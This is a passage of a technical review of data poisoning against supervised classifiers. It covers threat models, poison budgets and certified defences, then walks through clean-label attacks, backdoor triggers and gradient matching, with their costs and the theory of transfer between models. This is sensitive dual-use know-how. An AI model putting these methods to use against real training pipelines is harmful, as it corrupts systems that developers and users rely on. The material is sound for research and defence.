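# Data poisoning of supervised learning: transfer between models, certified defences and the cost of real attacks

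## Poisoning attacks on supervised learning and what surveys leave unanswered

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model predicts. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, for instance by putting a printed sticker on a stop sign. A poisoner acts before the victim model is trained, and so often has to work without seeing it.

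*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, traces the first poisoning attacks to computer-security work published in 2006. Some practical questions are still open. One is whether a poison (a training sample that the attacker has inserted or altered) still works when the victim trains a different model from the one the attacker expected. Another is whether a defence can provably resist poisoning and still classify accurately enough to be useful. A third is how much access and effort an attacker needs outside a laboratory.

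### How training works and where an attacker gets in

Supervised learning starts from labelled samples: pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ in which $x_i$ might be a photograph and $y_i$ the word "dog" or "parrot". The model $f_\theta$ is a function with adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. Training searches for the parameters that make the total error on the samples small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

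The loss $L$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. Each training sample adds one term to the sum, and the formula treats clean and poisoned samples alike. An attacker who controls a few samples therefore has some influence over $\theta^*$, and through it over predictions for inputs the attacker never touches. After training, the developer measures accuracy on held-out test data. If the attack does not change that accuracy, the developer has little reason to suspect anything.

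Data collection gives attackers the most opportunities. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive manipulation, where the attacker leaves corrupted files on the web for a scraper to find, from active manipulation, where the attacker sends samples directly to whatever collects them, such as a spam filter, a chatbot or a database of user profiles. Attackers can also tamper with labels, because many developers get theirs from outsiders. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of malware detection, where a developer can download labelled files from a vendor such as VirusTotal. Attackers can also target fine-tuning, where a developer takes a model that someone else has trained and trains it further on a smaller dataset. Fifty poisoned samples that would be a negligible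 share of a huge dataset can be a noticeable share of a small one.

Some developers hand the whole training run to a contractor. A dishonest contractor can change the data, the loss or the parameters directly, so transfer and budget hardly matter in that case.

In an early case, a 2008 paper by Nelson and colleagues attacked the email filter SpamBayes. Goldblum and colleagues describe SpamBayes as relying on a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how strongly each word points to spam and combines the estimates over a message. The attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence. Once these messages enter the training set labelled as spam, the estimates for the ordinary words rise and legitimate mail starts to score as spam. The attacker can choose words that match a sample of the victim's mail, or take them from a dictionary if no sample is available. In a narrower version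 of the attack, a company floods a customer with spam that mentions a competitor's name until the customer's filter rejects the competitor's promotions.

Nobody tampered with the labels in this example, and the poisoned messages were correctly labelled as spam. The attacker didn't have to break into the filter either, since anyone can send an email. The dictionary and matched versions of the attack differ in what the attacker knows about the victim's data.

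### Kinds of attack

An *indiscriminate* attack, such as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, aims to lower accuracy on test inputs in general. In the dog-and-parrot setting, an attacker could swap the labels on some of the photographs, which skews the classifier's boundary between the two classes and produces errors on both sides. Choosing which labels to swap does more damage per sample than swapping at random, but finding the best choice exactly is computationally intractable, so attackers use approximations.

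A *targeted* attack aims to change the prediction on particular, unmodified test inputs. For example, the attacker may want one photograph of a dog to be classified as "parrot" and all other predictions to stay the same. Overall accuracy barely changes, so the developer's test does not reveal the attack. An attack on a subpopulation, such as the members of one demographic group, concentrates errors in that part of the data and falls between targeted attacks and attacks that reduce overall accuracy.

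In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker teaches the model to misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues showed this in 2017 with traffic signs. They poisoned the training data with images of signs that had a small yellow sticker and a wrong label, and the trained classifier read a stop sign with such a sticker as a speed limit. It classified signs without the sticker normally. A backdoor lets the attacker affect a great many inputs, but unlike a targeted attack, it requires somebody to put the trigger on the input when the model is in use.

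In a *clean-label* attack, which can have any of these goals, the label on each poison looks correct to a human who checks it. To make the network classify the target dog as a parrot, the attacker takes photographs of parrots, keeps the label "parrot", and changes the pixels slightly so that the network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the dog. Clean-label attacks matter because many developers check their labels, or assign them themselves after collecting the images. However, Goldblum and colleagues point out that many published attacks allow changes so large that the images are visibly damaged, and they list "true" clean-label attacks among the unsolved problems.

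### What the attacker knows and may change

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the model and the test inputs. Knowledge of the model includes its architecture and training recipe: the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to images) and length of training.

The item about test inputs is easy to overlook. In several well-known targeted attacks, the poisons are computed against one exact image and then tested on that same image. This test is fair if the attacker will submit that file themselves. If a camera will take the picture, the attacker cannot know the light or the angle beforehand, so success on the original file is weak evidence of success on the camera's picture.

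In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything. Few real attackers do, but this is the right setting for testing a defence, since a defence that survives it should survive weaker attackers. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing of the model's internals. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box setting for partial knowledge, such as the architecture or a subset of the training data. Much of what poisoning papers call "black-box" assumes that the attacker can gather data resembling the victim's, train a substitute model on it (often called a "surrogate"), and compute poisons against that model in the hope that they also work on the victim's. Some of these attacks would count as grey-box under Zhao and colleagues' definition, so a reader comparing two "black-box" success rates has to check what each attacker knew.

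Attackers can insert new samples, alter existing ones, relabel them, or combine these. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on proofs of robustness, treats bounded and unbounded attacks as separate threat models. A bounded attacker can only change samples by a limited amount, like someone who must get doctored photographs past a human reviewer, while an unbounded attacker, such as a spammer, can inject arbitrary data points.

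These assumptions vary with the kind of attack. The sticker backdoor needs almost no knowledge of the victim model, because the attacker can choose any trigger and the attack works on any network flexible enough to learn it. Goldblum and colleagues call such attacks model-agnostic. Clean-label attacks usually have to be computed using a particular model, so whether they transfer to other models matters most for them.

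### Budgets

The poison budget is the number of training samples the attacker controls, given as either a count or a fraction of the training set. A fixed count becomes a smaller fraction as the dataset grows. For example, 500 poisoned images are 1% of a training set of 50,000 but only 0.01% of a set of 5 million, where an attacker who needed 1% would have to place 50,000. Collecting more clean data makes poisoning harder if success depends on the fraction, but if success depends on the count, more data gives no protection and may help the attacker by adding sources that nobody checks.

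Published poisoning budgets are hard to compare because some are given as counts and others as percentages. In one section on language models, Zhao and colleagues report an attack that needed as few as 100 poisoned samples and another that worked at a rate of 5%. Without the size of each training set, readers can't tell which attack was harder to carry out. The classification table in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* puts everything up to 10% of the training set in its lowest band. For a dataset of a million images, that band includes attacks that need as many as 100,000 poisoned images, which is a lot for an outsider to plant.

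Some indiscriminate attacks on deep networks assume control of nearly the whole training set. Cinà and colleagues remark that it is unsurprising that attacks succeed under those conditions. Such attacks are a weak model of an outsider tampering with someone's data. The technique better suits a data owner who perturbs all their data before publishing it so that nobody else can train a good model on it.

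### Certificates

Most defences, such as discarding samples that look like outliers or pruning neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, rely on their designers' tests against known attacks. This leaves them vulnerable to attackers who know how they work. Koh and colleagues defeated outlier filters by placing their poisoned samples close together so that none stood out. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes traditional defences as often specific to one attack or one model, which is also the usual reason for seeking proofs of robustness instead.

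A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated poison budget, including attacks not yet invented, can change a given prediction or push accuracy below a given level. A test input's certified radius is the largest budget for which the proof holds. The certified accuracy at budget $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least $r$.

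Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 10 poisons. Its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without poisoning, is 90%, and its certified accuracy at a budget of 10 is 60%. The other 30 correct predictions might survive an attack with 10 poisons, but there is no proof either way. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under such an attack, and real attacks may reduce accuracy by much less than 30 percentage points.

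A certified radius also means little unless the model's accuracy is known. A classifier that labels every input "dog" regardless of its training data has an unlimited certified radius, because no poison can affect it. On a test set that is half dogs, its certified accuracy is 50% at every poisoning budget. The open problem is to prove resistance for a useful model.

### What the surveys ask for

Goldblum and colleagues list open problems separately for training-only attacks (their name for attacks that need no trigger at test time), backdoors and defences. Three items on the training-only list concern transfer or what the attacker needs. Existing attacks implicitly assume that the attacker knows the whole training dataset. Many weaken when the victim's architecture, optimiser or augmentation differs from the original experiment. The attacks that work best on networks trained from scratch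 require a lot of computation, because they must account for how each change to the poisons affects training. Two training-only attacks had nevertheless succeeded against Google's commercial AutoML service, whose internals the attackers did not control. Goldblum and colleagues took this as a sign that robust transfer is achievable and that controlled measurement was missing. In the backdoor list, they also call for clean-label attacks that work across architectures.

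Goldblum and colleagues mention certification only in their list for defences, where they judge certified defences "still far from producing meaningful guarantees" in realistic, large-scale settings. They also report that differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one sample can affect the model, protects against poisoning far better in experiments than its theory guarantees. Either the attacks in those experiments were too weak or the theory is too pessimistic, and in 2020 nobody knew which. Certification has changed in the six years since, so their verdict on it is more useful as a statement of the problem than as a report on its current state.

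The open challenges in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* are mostly about realism. Cinà and colleagues want threat models in which the attacker knows little and controls a small percentage of the data, trials against real applications, and attacks that need little enough computation to run on modern networks. They also want defences tested adaptively, by attackers who know the defence and try to get round it. By their count, around fifty defences had been tested against backdoors with a patch as trigger, eleven against triggers such as sunglasses or a facial expression, and none against optimised clean-label indiscriminate attacks. They note that stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) adds some resistance but slightly reduces clean accuracy, and they ask for such trade-offs to be established, along with impossibility results showing what no defence can do. Whether certification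 is possible at an acceptable accuracy is a question of this kind, though they do not put it that way. The survey has a section on transfer but does not list it as a separate challenge.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?*, a shorter article by largely the same team, concludes that we are not. Its reasons, which overlap with those in the longer survey, are that threat models require the entire training set, attacks do not scale, and there are too few adaptive tests to know where the defences fail. Zhao and colleagues explicitly name cross-model transferability as future work, especially for attackers with limited information, and call for attacks that use less poisoned data and less computation. They deliberately exclude defences, so they do not discuss certification.

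None of the four surveys explicitly raises transfer, certification and real-world cost together. Goldblum and colleagues come nearest, with the three spread over their lists, but by "cost" they mostly mean computing time. The call for realistic threat models in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* comes closer to covering what it takes to get a poisoned file into somebody's dataset. Similar requests still appear in recent work. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves other architectures, more realistic threat models and attackers with limited control to future work, though it is a small study of two representative attacks and proves little about the field.

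### Why the questions belong together

How well poisons transfer between models determines how much an attacker has to know. If poisons computed on a substitute model work on most victims, an outsider with a modest computer and some similar data is a threat. If they fail whenever the victim changes the learning rate, the attacker needs inside information about the training setup, which far fewer people have.

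The number of samples an attacker can poison depends on their access to the data. Someone who can edit one web page might place a handful of samples in a scraped dataset, while someone who runs a popular image host could place thousands. A certificate is useful only if its radius covers the number the attacker could place. If an attacker can get 200 images into the training set, a prediction with a certified radius of 20 has no proven protection against them. A prediction with a certified radius of 300 is safe however well the poisons transfer, because the proof covers every possible choice of poisons, including those an insider would compute with full knowledge of the model. When the attacker can exceed the radius, both access and transfer determine who can mount the attack, except for simple backdoors, which don't need a matching model.

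## How poisoned samples are computed on a substitute model

A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger needs no substitute model, since the attacker has nothing to compute beforehand. The attacker does need one when the labels have to look right. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) note in *Bullseye Polytope*, a paper on one of the attacks below, that clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors rely on optimised poisons.

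A targeted attack is easy for an attacker who can mislabel data, because they can insert the target image itself under the wrong label. A clean-label attacker has to use a model to compute small changes to correctly labelled images that alter the prediction on a different image. If they cannot access the victim model, they use a substitute.

### The bilevel problem

Suppose the training set has $N$ samples and the attacker may alter the first $P$ of them, so that $P$ is the poison budget as a count. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each of these images, hoping that the trained model will give the target input $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$:

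$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, typically 8 or 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and $\delta_i$ is zero for samples the attacker doesn't control. The expression on the right is ordinary training on clean data plus poisons, and the one on the left is the attack loss at the resulting parameters. This is called a bilevel problem because one minimisation is nested inside another. For an indiscriminate attack, the expression on the left instead maximises the loss on clean validation data.

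Poisons are hard to compute because the trained parameters $\theta^*(\delta)$ change whenever a poison changes, and the direct way to find the new parameters is to train again. CIFAR-10, the standard test bed for these attacks, has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes. A budget of 1% is 500 images of 3,072 numbers each, or about 1.5 million numbers, which is far too many to choose by trial and error. Calculus gives the effect of changing all of them at once, but the derivative has to pass through the whole training run. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the length of that run at roughly 100,000 steps in its setting. The published attacks differ mainly in how they avoid differentiating through the whole run.

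### Differentiating through training

For a simple enough model, an attacker can compute exactly how a tiny change to a poisoned sample shifts the decision boundary, without retraining. A support vector machine separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can, and only the training points on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine where the boundary lies. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used the fact that the optimal boundary satisfies a known set of equations, which must still hold after the poisoned sample moves by a tiny amount. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution is the shift in the boundary.

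The attack starts from training data, validation data and a copy of one training point with its label flipped. It moves the copy in small steps that increase the validation loss, updating the support vector machine after each step, and returns a single poison. In example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, one mislabelled poison raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, but the training set had only 100 images. The steps must be small because the derivative used to choose them is valid only while the sets of points on, inside and outside the margin stay the same. The attack stalls if the poison moves to where it no longer influences the boundary.

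The same trick works for other models whose training has a well-defined optimum. When the validation loss depends on the poison $x_p$ only through the parameters, its gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}} = -\,(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}})\,(\nabla_\theta^2 L_{\text{train}})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$$

The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, note that for $p$ parameters the computing time grows as $p^3$ and the memory as $p^2$. Their test network had more than 450,000 parameters, so the matrix would have had about 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid building the matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached its optimum with high precision, and people usually stop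 training neural networks well before that.

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the optimum with the parameters reached after a fixed number of training steps, between 60 and 200 in most of their experiments. Their method, back-gradient descent, starts from those parameters and runs the updates in reverse, accumulating the derivative with respect to the poison. Reversing the updates avoids storing the whole training run in memory. The method takes the partly trained parameters, the learning rate, the data and the current poison, and returns the direction in which to move that poison.

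This attack worked on small models. When the attacker controlled 15% of a 100-sample training set, the error of two linear spam classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. The attack had little effect on a convolutional network, the usual type for images. Ten poisons among 1,000 digit images barely changed its error, while the same number raised a logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues cautiously suggested that deep networks might be more resilient. In hindsight, the result was due to a weak attack. Huang and colleagues argue that numerical errors build up over a long chain of steps, and that an exact gradient for one network produces poisons that fit only that network.

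### Working in feature space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, left training out of the calculation altogether. Their attack suits a developer who downloads a trained network, freezes everything except the last layer and trains only that layer on new data. The frozen part, the feature extractor $\phi$, turns an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer draws a linear boundary between such lists. To get a dog classified as a parrot, the attacker starts from a parrot photograph $b$ and solves

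$$x_p=\arg\min_x \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2$$

In this method, called feature collision, the first term moves the poison close to the dog in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the original parrot. When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary has to shift to put the poison on the parrot side, so the dog is classified as a parrot too.

On a dog-versus-fish task with 1,800 clean training images, Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 attacks with one poison each, and all of them succeeded. They explain that this success rate should not be expected in general, because the last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, and so could always fit the poison. The attacker doesn't need to know the training data but does need to know the feature extractor, which is plausible if the victim uses a well-known public network.

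Feature collision fails when the victim retrains the feature extractor. The poison sits beside the target only because the attacker exploits flaws in the early layers. Training on the poison under its correct label repairs those flaws, so the poison returns to its own class and the target stays where it was. Shafahi and colleagues found that the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average when the early layers were frozen, but hardly at all when they were retrained. They worked around this by overlaying a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, on each of 50 poisons made from different photographs. This succeeded about 60% of the time with a bird target and dog poisons, though the overlay is plainly visible at 50% opacity. The victims in those tests started from pretrained weights. When Huang and colleagues tried feature collision on networks trained from random weights, it never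 worked at any budget.

Even with a frozen extractor, the attacker may not know which one the victim uses, and a poison that collides with the target in one feature space may miss it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore surround the target with several poisons. Suppose the target's feature vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with no negative weights and weights that sum to one. Any linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class must then put the target there too, because the region where a linear classifier assigns a given label is convex and contains every such average of its points. Geometrically, the target lies inside the shape that has the poisons as its corners, hence the name convex polytope attack. With substitute models numbered $i=1,\dots,m$ and poisons $z_1,\dots,z_k$,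 the attacker chooses the poisons and the weights $w_{ij}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\frac{\|a_i-t_i\|^2}{\|t_i\|^2},\qquad t_i=\phi_i(x_t),\quad a_i=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\phi_i(z_j)$$

Here $t_i$ is the target's feature vector in substitute $i$, and $a_i$ is the weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with weights that may differ between substitutes. In the experiments, the algorithm took a picture of a frog, five pictures of ships and 12 or 18 substitute models, and produced slightly altered versions of the five ship pictures. It alternates between finding the best weights and adjusting the images, for up to 4,000 rounds. This version almost never works if the victim retrains the feature extractor, so Zhu and colleagues apply the objective at several depths of each network at once. That restored much of the success, except on an architecture very unlike the substitutes.

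Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that the loss in Zhu and colleagues' objective reaches zero once the target is just inside the polytope, so nothing pushes the target further in. It ends up near an edge, where a slightly different feature space can leave it outside. Their bullseye polytope attack fixes every weight at $1/k$, so the average of the poisons has to land on the target. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the algorithm. Feature collision is stricter because it requires every poison to match the target, while the poisons in the bullseye attack can stay well apart. Zhu and colleagues were therefore not quite right to describe feature collision as the equal-weights case of their own objective.

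An attacker can also replace the single target image with the mean of several photographs of the same object. Against a frozen extractor, an attack that used five views of a car instead of one, with no extra poisons, worked on about half of the views it had not used. This partly addresses the case where the attacker cannot know the camera's angle.

### Looking a few steps ahead

MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, returns to the bilevel problem but differentiates through only two training steps. From parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

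$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1)$$

on clean data plus poisons, and then changes the poisons in the direction that lowers the attack loss at $\theta_2$. The idea is that if the poisons push the parameters the right way over any two steps, they will do so over the whole run.

Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a single network overfit to its current weights and did not work on a newly initialised one. They therefore used 24 substitute models, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the attack loss across them. After every update to the poisons, each substitute trained for one more epoch (one pass through the data) on clean images. Substitutes that reached the end of their training schedule restarted from new random weights.

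MetaPoison takes the training set, the target, the wrong label and the 24 partly trained models, and after 60 updates it outputs a batch of poisons, often 500. It was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch, and it succeeded 72% of the time on one standard architecture at a budget of 1%. Attackers can also use it for goals that feature collision does not allow, such as having a target misclassified into any wrong class. However, each look-ahead covers clean images as well as poisons, so the computation grows with the victim's dataset, and the attacker needs that dataset or a good imitation.

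### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, removed the look-ahead. They start from the attack that a clean-label attacker isn't allowed: inserting the target with the wrong label. That would work because each training step on the mislabelled target would follow the gradient of the attack loss. So the poisons don't have to resemble the target, in pixels or in features, as long as they produce a similar gradient. Write

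$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_t),y_{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_{\text{poison}}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

for the gradient the attacker wants and the one the poisons supply. The attack minimises

$$B(\delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_{\text{poison}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\;\|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Geiping and colleagues chose the angle because gradient lengths vary too much over a training run to be matched throughout. For small, thin networks, they found that using the squared distance between the gradients gave a stronger attack.

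The attacker needs one model trained on clean data, the target and $P$ images from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. The attacker keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ fixed and changes the pixels over 250 steps, producing slightly altered versions of the $P$ images with their original labels. The calculation doesn't use the clean training images, so the amount of computation depends on the number of poisons and not on the size of the dataset. The method's weak point is that it uses a single $\theta$, while the victim's parameters pass through thousands of other values during training, where the method doesn't directly align the gradients.

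### Devices added for the sake of transfer

All the later attacks add something to stop the poisons from fitting one substitute too closely. The most obvious is an ensemble, in which the attacker optimises the poisons against several substitutes together. Zhu and colleagues trained three copies of each architecture and used dropout, which switches off random neurons, to get a slightly different network in each round of the calculation with little extra computation. Bullseye polytope averages several dropout draws per round, because a single draw made the optimisation too noisy. Geiping and colleagues report a modest but steady gain from ensembles, but considered them too computationally demanding for large datasets.

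In MetaPoison, the attacker re-initialises the substitute models with new random weights while the poisons are still being optimised. In gradient matching, the attacker runs the calculation eight times from different random perturbations and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $B$. These restarts protect against an unlucky starting point, but unlike re-initialisation, they don't expose the poisons to any new model.

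Augmentation is the technique that needs the least computation. The victim's random crops and flips can disrupt a carefully tuned pattern of pixels, so Geiping and colleagues apply the same random changes while they compute the poisons, and differentiate through them. In their CIFAR-10 test, with a budget of 1%, poisons made without augmentation succeeded every time against victims who didn't augment, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who did. Augmenting while crafting the poisons raised the success rate against victims who augment to 91%. Each figure comes from ten targets with eight victim models per target, so the exact values are rough, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight models without adding computation.

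### What the computation costs

| Attack | Task | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | 5 poisons, frozen extractor, 18 substitutes | 1,002 minutes | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| Bullseye polytope | Same | 47 minutes | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| Convex polytope | 5 poisons, retrained extractor, 12 substitutes | 1,180 minutes | Aghakhani and colleagues |
| Bullseye polytope | Same | 15 minutes, or 98 with three dropout draws | Aghakhani and colleagues |
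| MetaPoison | 500 poisons, CIFAR-10, 24 substitutes | About 6 GPU-hours | Huang and colleagues |
| MetaPoison | ImageNet | Over 500 GPU-days (an estimate) | Geiping and colleagues |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | Under 4 GPU-hours | Geiping and colleagues |

The polytope times are for one graphics card, an NVIDIA Titan RTX, and the tasks differ too much for a close comparison between papers. Within a paper, the differences are large. Measuring a success rate over 50 targets would take about 35 days on one card for convex polytope with a frozen extractor, and under two days for bullseye. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that researchers can't test defences properly if each attack takes most of a day.

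Estimates of how much computation MetaPoison needs depend on what is counted. Huang and colleagues count passes through the network per poison and get 5,760, fewer than half of the 12,000 reported for feature collision. Geiping and colleagues include the clean images that each look-ahead has to process, and get the equivalent of about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. The victims in the MetaPoison experiments trained for 200 epochs, so this is equivalent to about 45 training runs. That is feasible on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, it leads to the estimate of 500 GPU-days.

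Gradient matching cut the time needed to compute poisoned samples for ImageNet to an afternoon on one GPU. Geiping and colleagues could use publicly available pretrained networks as substitutes, so an attacker doesn't need to train an ImageNet model. With 0.05% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against newly trained networks with the same architecture as the substitute. By then, computing power was no longer much of an obstacle, at least for image classifiers of that size.

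These attacks date from 2012 to 2020. Their mechanisms are worth knowing, but their success rates are little guide to what a present-day attacker could do. By the end of that period, bullseye polytope had replaced convex polytope for attacking fine-tuned models, and gradient matching had replaced feature collision and MetaPoison for attacking models trained from scratch. In an independent benchmark that Aghakhani and colleagues cite, gradient matching was far ahead on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, but bullseye polytope came first on TinyImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, even though it was designed for fine-tuned models. Its success rate there was 44%, 12 percentage points higher than that of gradient matching.

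## Why a poison made for one model may fail on another

In one example, a training set has ten class-A points at 0 on a number line and ten class-B points at 4. A simple classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two class means, at 2. An attacker inserts one point at 11, labelled A. The mean of class A rises to 11/11 = 1, the boundary moves to 2.5, and the classifier now labels a B input at 2.3 as A.

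Suppose the victim uses medians instead of means. Class A now has ten points at 0 and one at 11, so its median is still 0. The boundary stays at 2, and the classifier labels the input at 2.3 correctly. The poison does not transfer, and moving it from 11 to 11,000 would make no difference. To move the median, the attacker would need ten poisons, as many as there are clean points in the class.

When trained on clean data, the two classifiers have the same decision boundary, so they make identical predictions. An attacker who chose a substitute model because it agreed with the victim on clean inputs would therefore have no warning that the poison might fail on the victim. Transfer depends on whether the two models respond the same way to a change in their training data.

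### What survives the change of model

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked this out for evasion and for indiscriminate poisoning. In the poisoning case, the attacker starts with a poison at $x$ and moves it by $\delta$ to raise the victim's loss $L$ on clean validation data. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which that loss rises as the poison moves in each direction, including the effect of retraining. For a small move,

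$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L$$

The attacker cannot compute $\nabla_x L$ without the victim model, so they use the gradient of the substitute's loss, $\nabla_x\hat L$. If the move may have length at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice on the substitute is to go the full distance along its gradient:

$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat L}{\|\nabla_x\hat L\|}$$

Putting this move into the victim's formula gives

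$$\Delta L\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat L^\top\,\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x\hat L\|}=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who has the victim model itself gets $\varphi=0$ and an increase of $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|$. Dividing one by the other leaves $\cos\varphi$, which is the share of the white-box effect that survives.

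For example, suppose the victim's gradient is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. An attacker with full knowledge raises the victim's loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the substitute's gradient is $(2,0)$, the attacker moves the poison 0.1 along the first feature only, and the victim's loss rises by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. That is 60% of the white-box effect, which matches the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, 0.6. If the substitute's gradient is $(4,-3)$, at right angles to the victim's, the move doesn't change the victim's loss. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the move lowers the victim's loss.

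The cosine is the exact share only when the attack limits the straight-line length of the move. Most image attacks instead limit the change to each pixel separately. The attacker then does best by changing every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so transfer depends on how often the two models' gradients agree in sign and how strongly those pixels affect the victim model. Gradient matching, described in the previous section, also uses a cosine, but it compares two gradients with respect to the parameters of a single model.

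Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that govern transfer:

- The size of the victim's input gradient, $\|\nabla_x L\|$, sets the ceiling for any attacker. For the median classifier it is zero, so no substitute would have helped.
- The alignment, $\cos\varphi$, sets the share of that ceiling which an attacker with a substitute can reach.
- The variability of the substitute's loss is its variance at a given point when the attacker retrains the substitute on fresh samples from the same population. If it is high, the position that looked best for the poison may be a quirk of one sample.

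The formula contains only size and alignment. The case for variability rests on a separate argument about where the attacker's search ends up, and the poisoning experiments gave that argument less support.

### Regularisation and the choice of substitute

To test the analysis on poisoning, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each training set had 500 images, and the attacker added at most 125 poisons, or 20% of the enlarged set. The substitutes were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and with weak regularisation. The victims also included random forests and small neural networks.

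As expected from the analysis, the weakly regularised version of each learning algorithm had larger input gradients and was damaged more by white-box poisoning. For a support vector machine, this is because the gradient is proportional to the weight that training gives to the poison, and strong regularisation keeps that weight small. Gradient size indicates vulnerability only between versions of the same algorithm, so a support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to poison.

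The best substitute for the attacker was usually one regularised about as strongly as the victim, because its gradients aligned better with the victim's. Strongly regularised logistic and ridge substitutes were an exception and seemed to transfer better to linear victims in general. Alignment correlated with the ratio of black-box to white-box error, which is consistent with the cosine formula. Low variability mattered less, and among support vector machines the more variable substitutes transferred better.

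In the same paper's evasion experiments, however, strongly regularised substitutes did best on average across victims, even when the attacker trained them on a fifth of the data. An evasion attacker can thus choose a strongly regularised substitute without knowing much about the victim, while a poisoner gains from learning how strongly the victim is regularised. Demontis and colleagues mention that attackers can estimate this with existing techniques for stealing such settings. But a poisoner acts before the victim model exists, so the estimate would presumably have to come from an earlier version of the model.

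Random forests were quite robust to the transferred poisons, as were neural networks when the substitute was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these victim models are flexible enough to fit an outlying poison without changing their predictions elsewhere. The finding that simpler models are safer can still hold, because it compares models within one algorithm rather than across algorithms, but using a simpler model is not a general defence.

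A second test used photographs of faces, with 300 training images. The main findings held, but the difference in average transfer between strongly and weakly regularised substitutes was no longer statistically significant. Demontis and colleagues attributed this to the small training sets.

### Four kinds of ignorance

The gradient analysis treats the substitute as given. In practice it differs from the victim model because the attacker lacks particular pieces of information, and some of these matter much more than others. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, separate them into four dimensions, whose initials give their framework its name:

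- Features: which of the victim's input features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows of the learning algorithm, including its architecture and settings.
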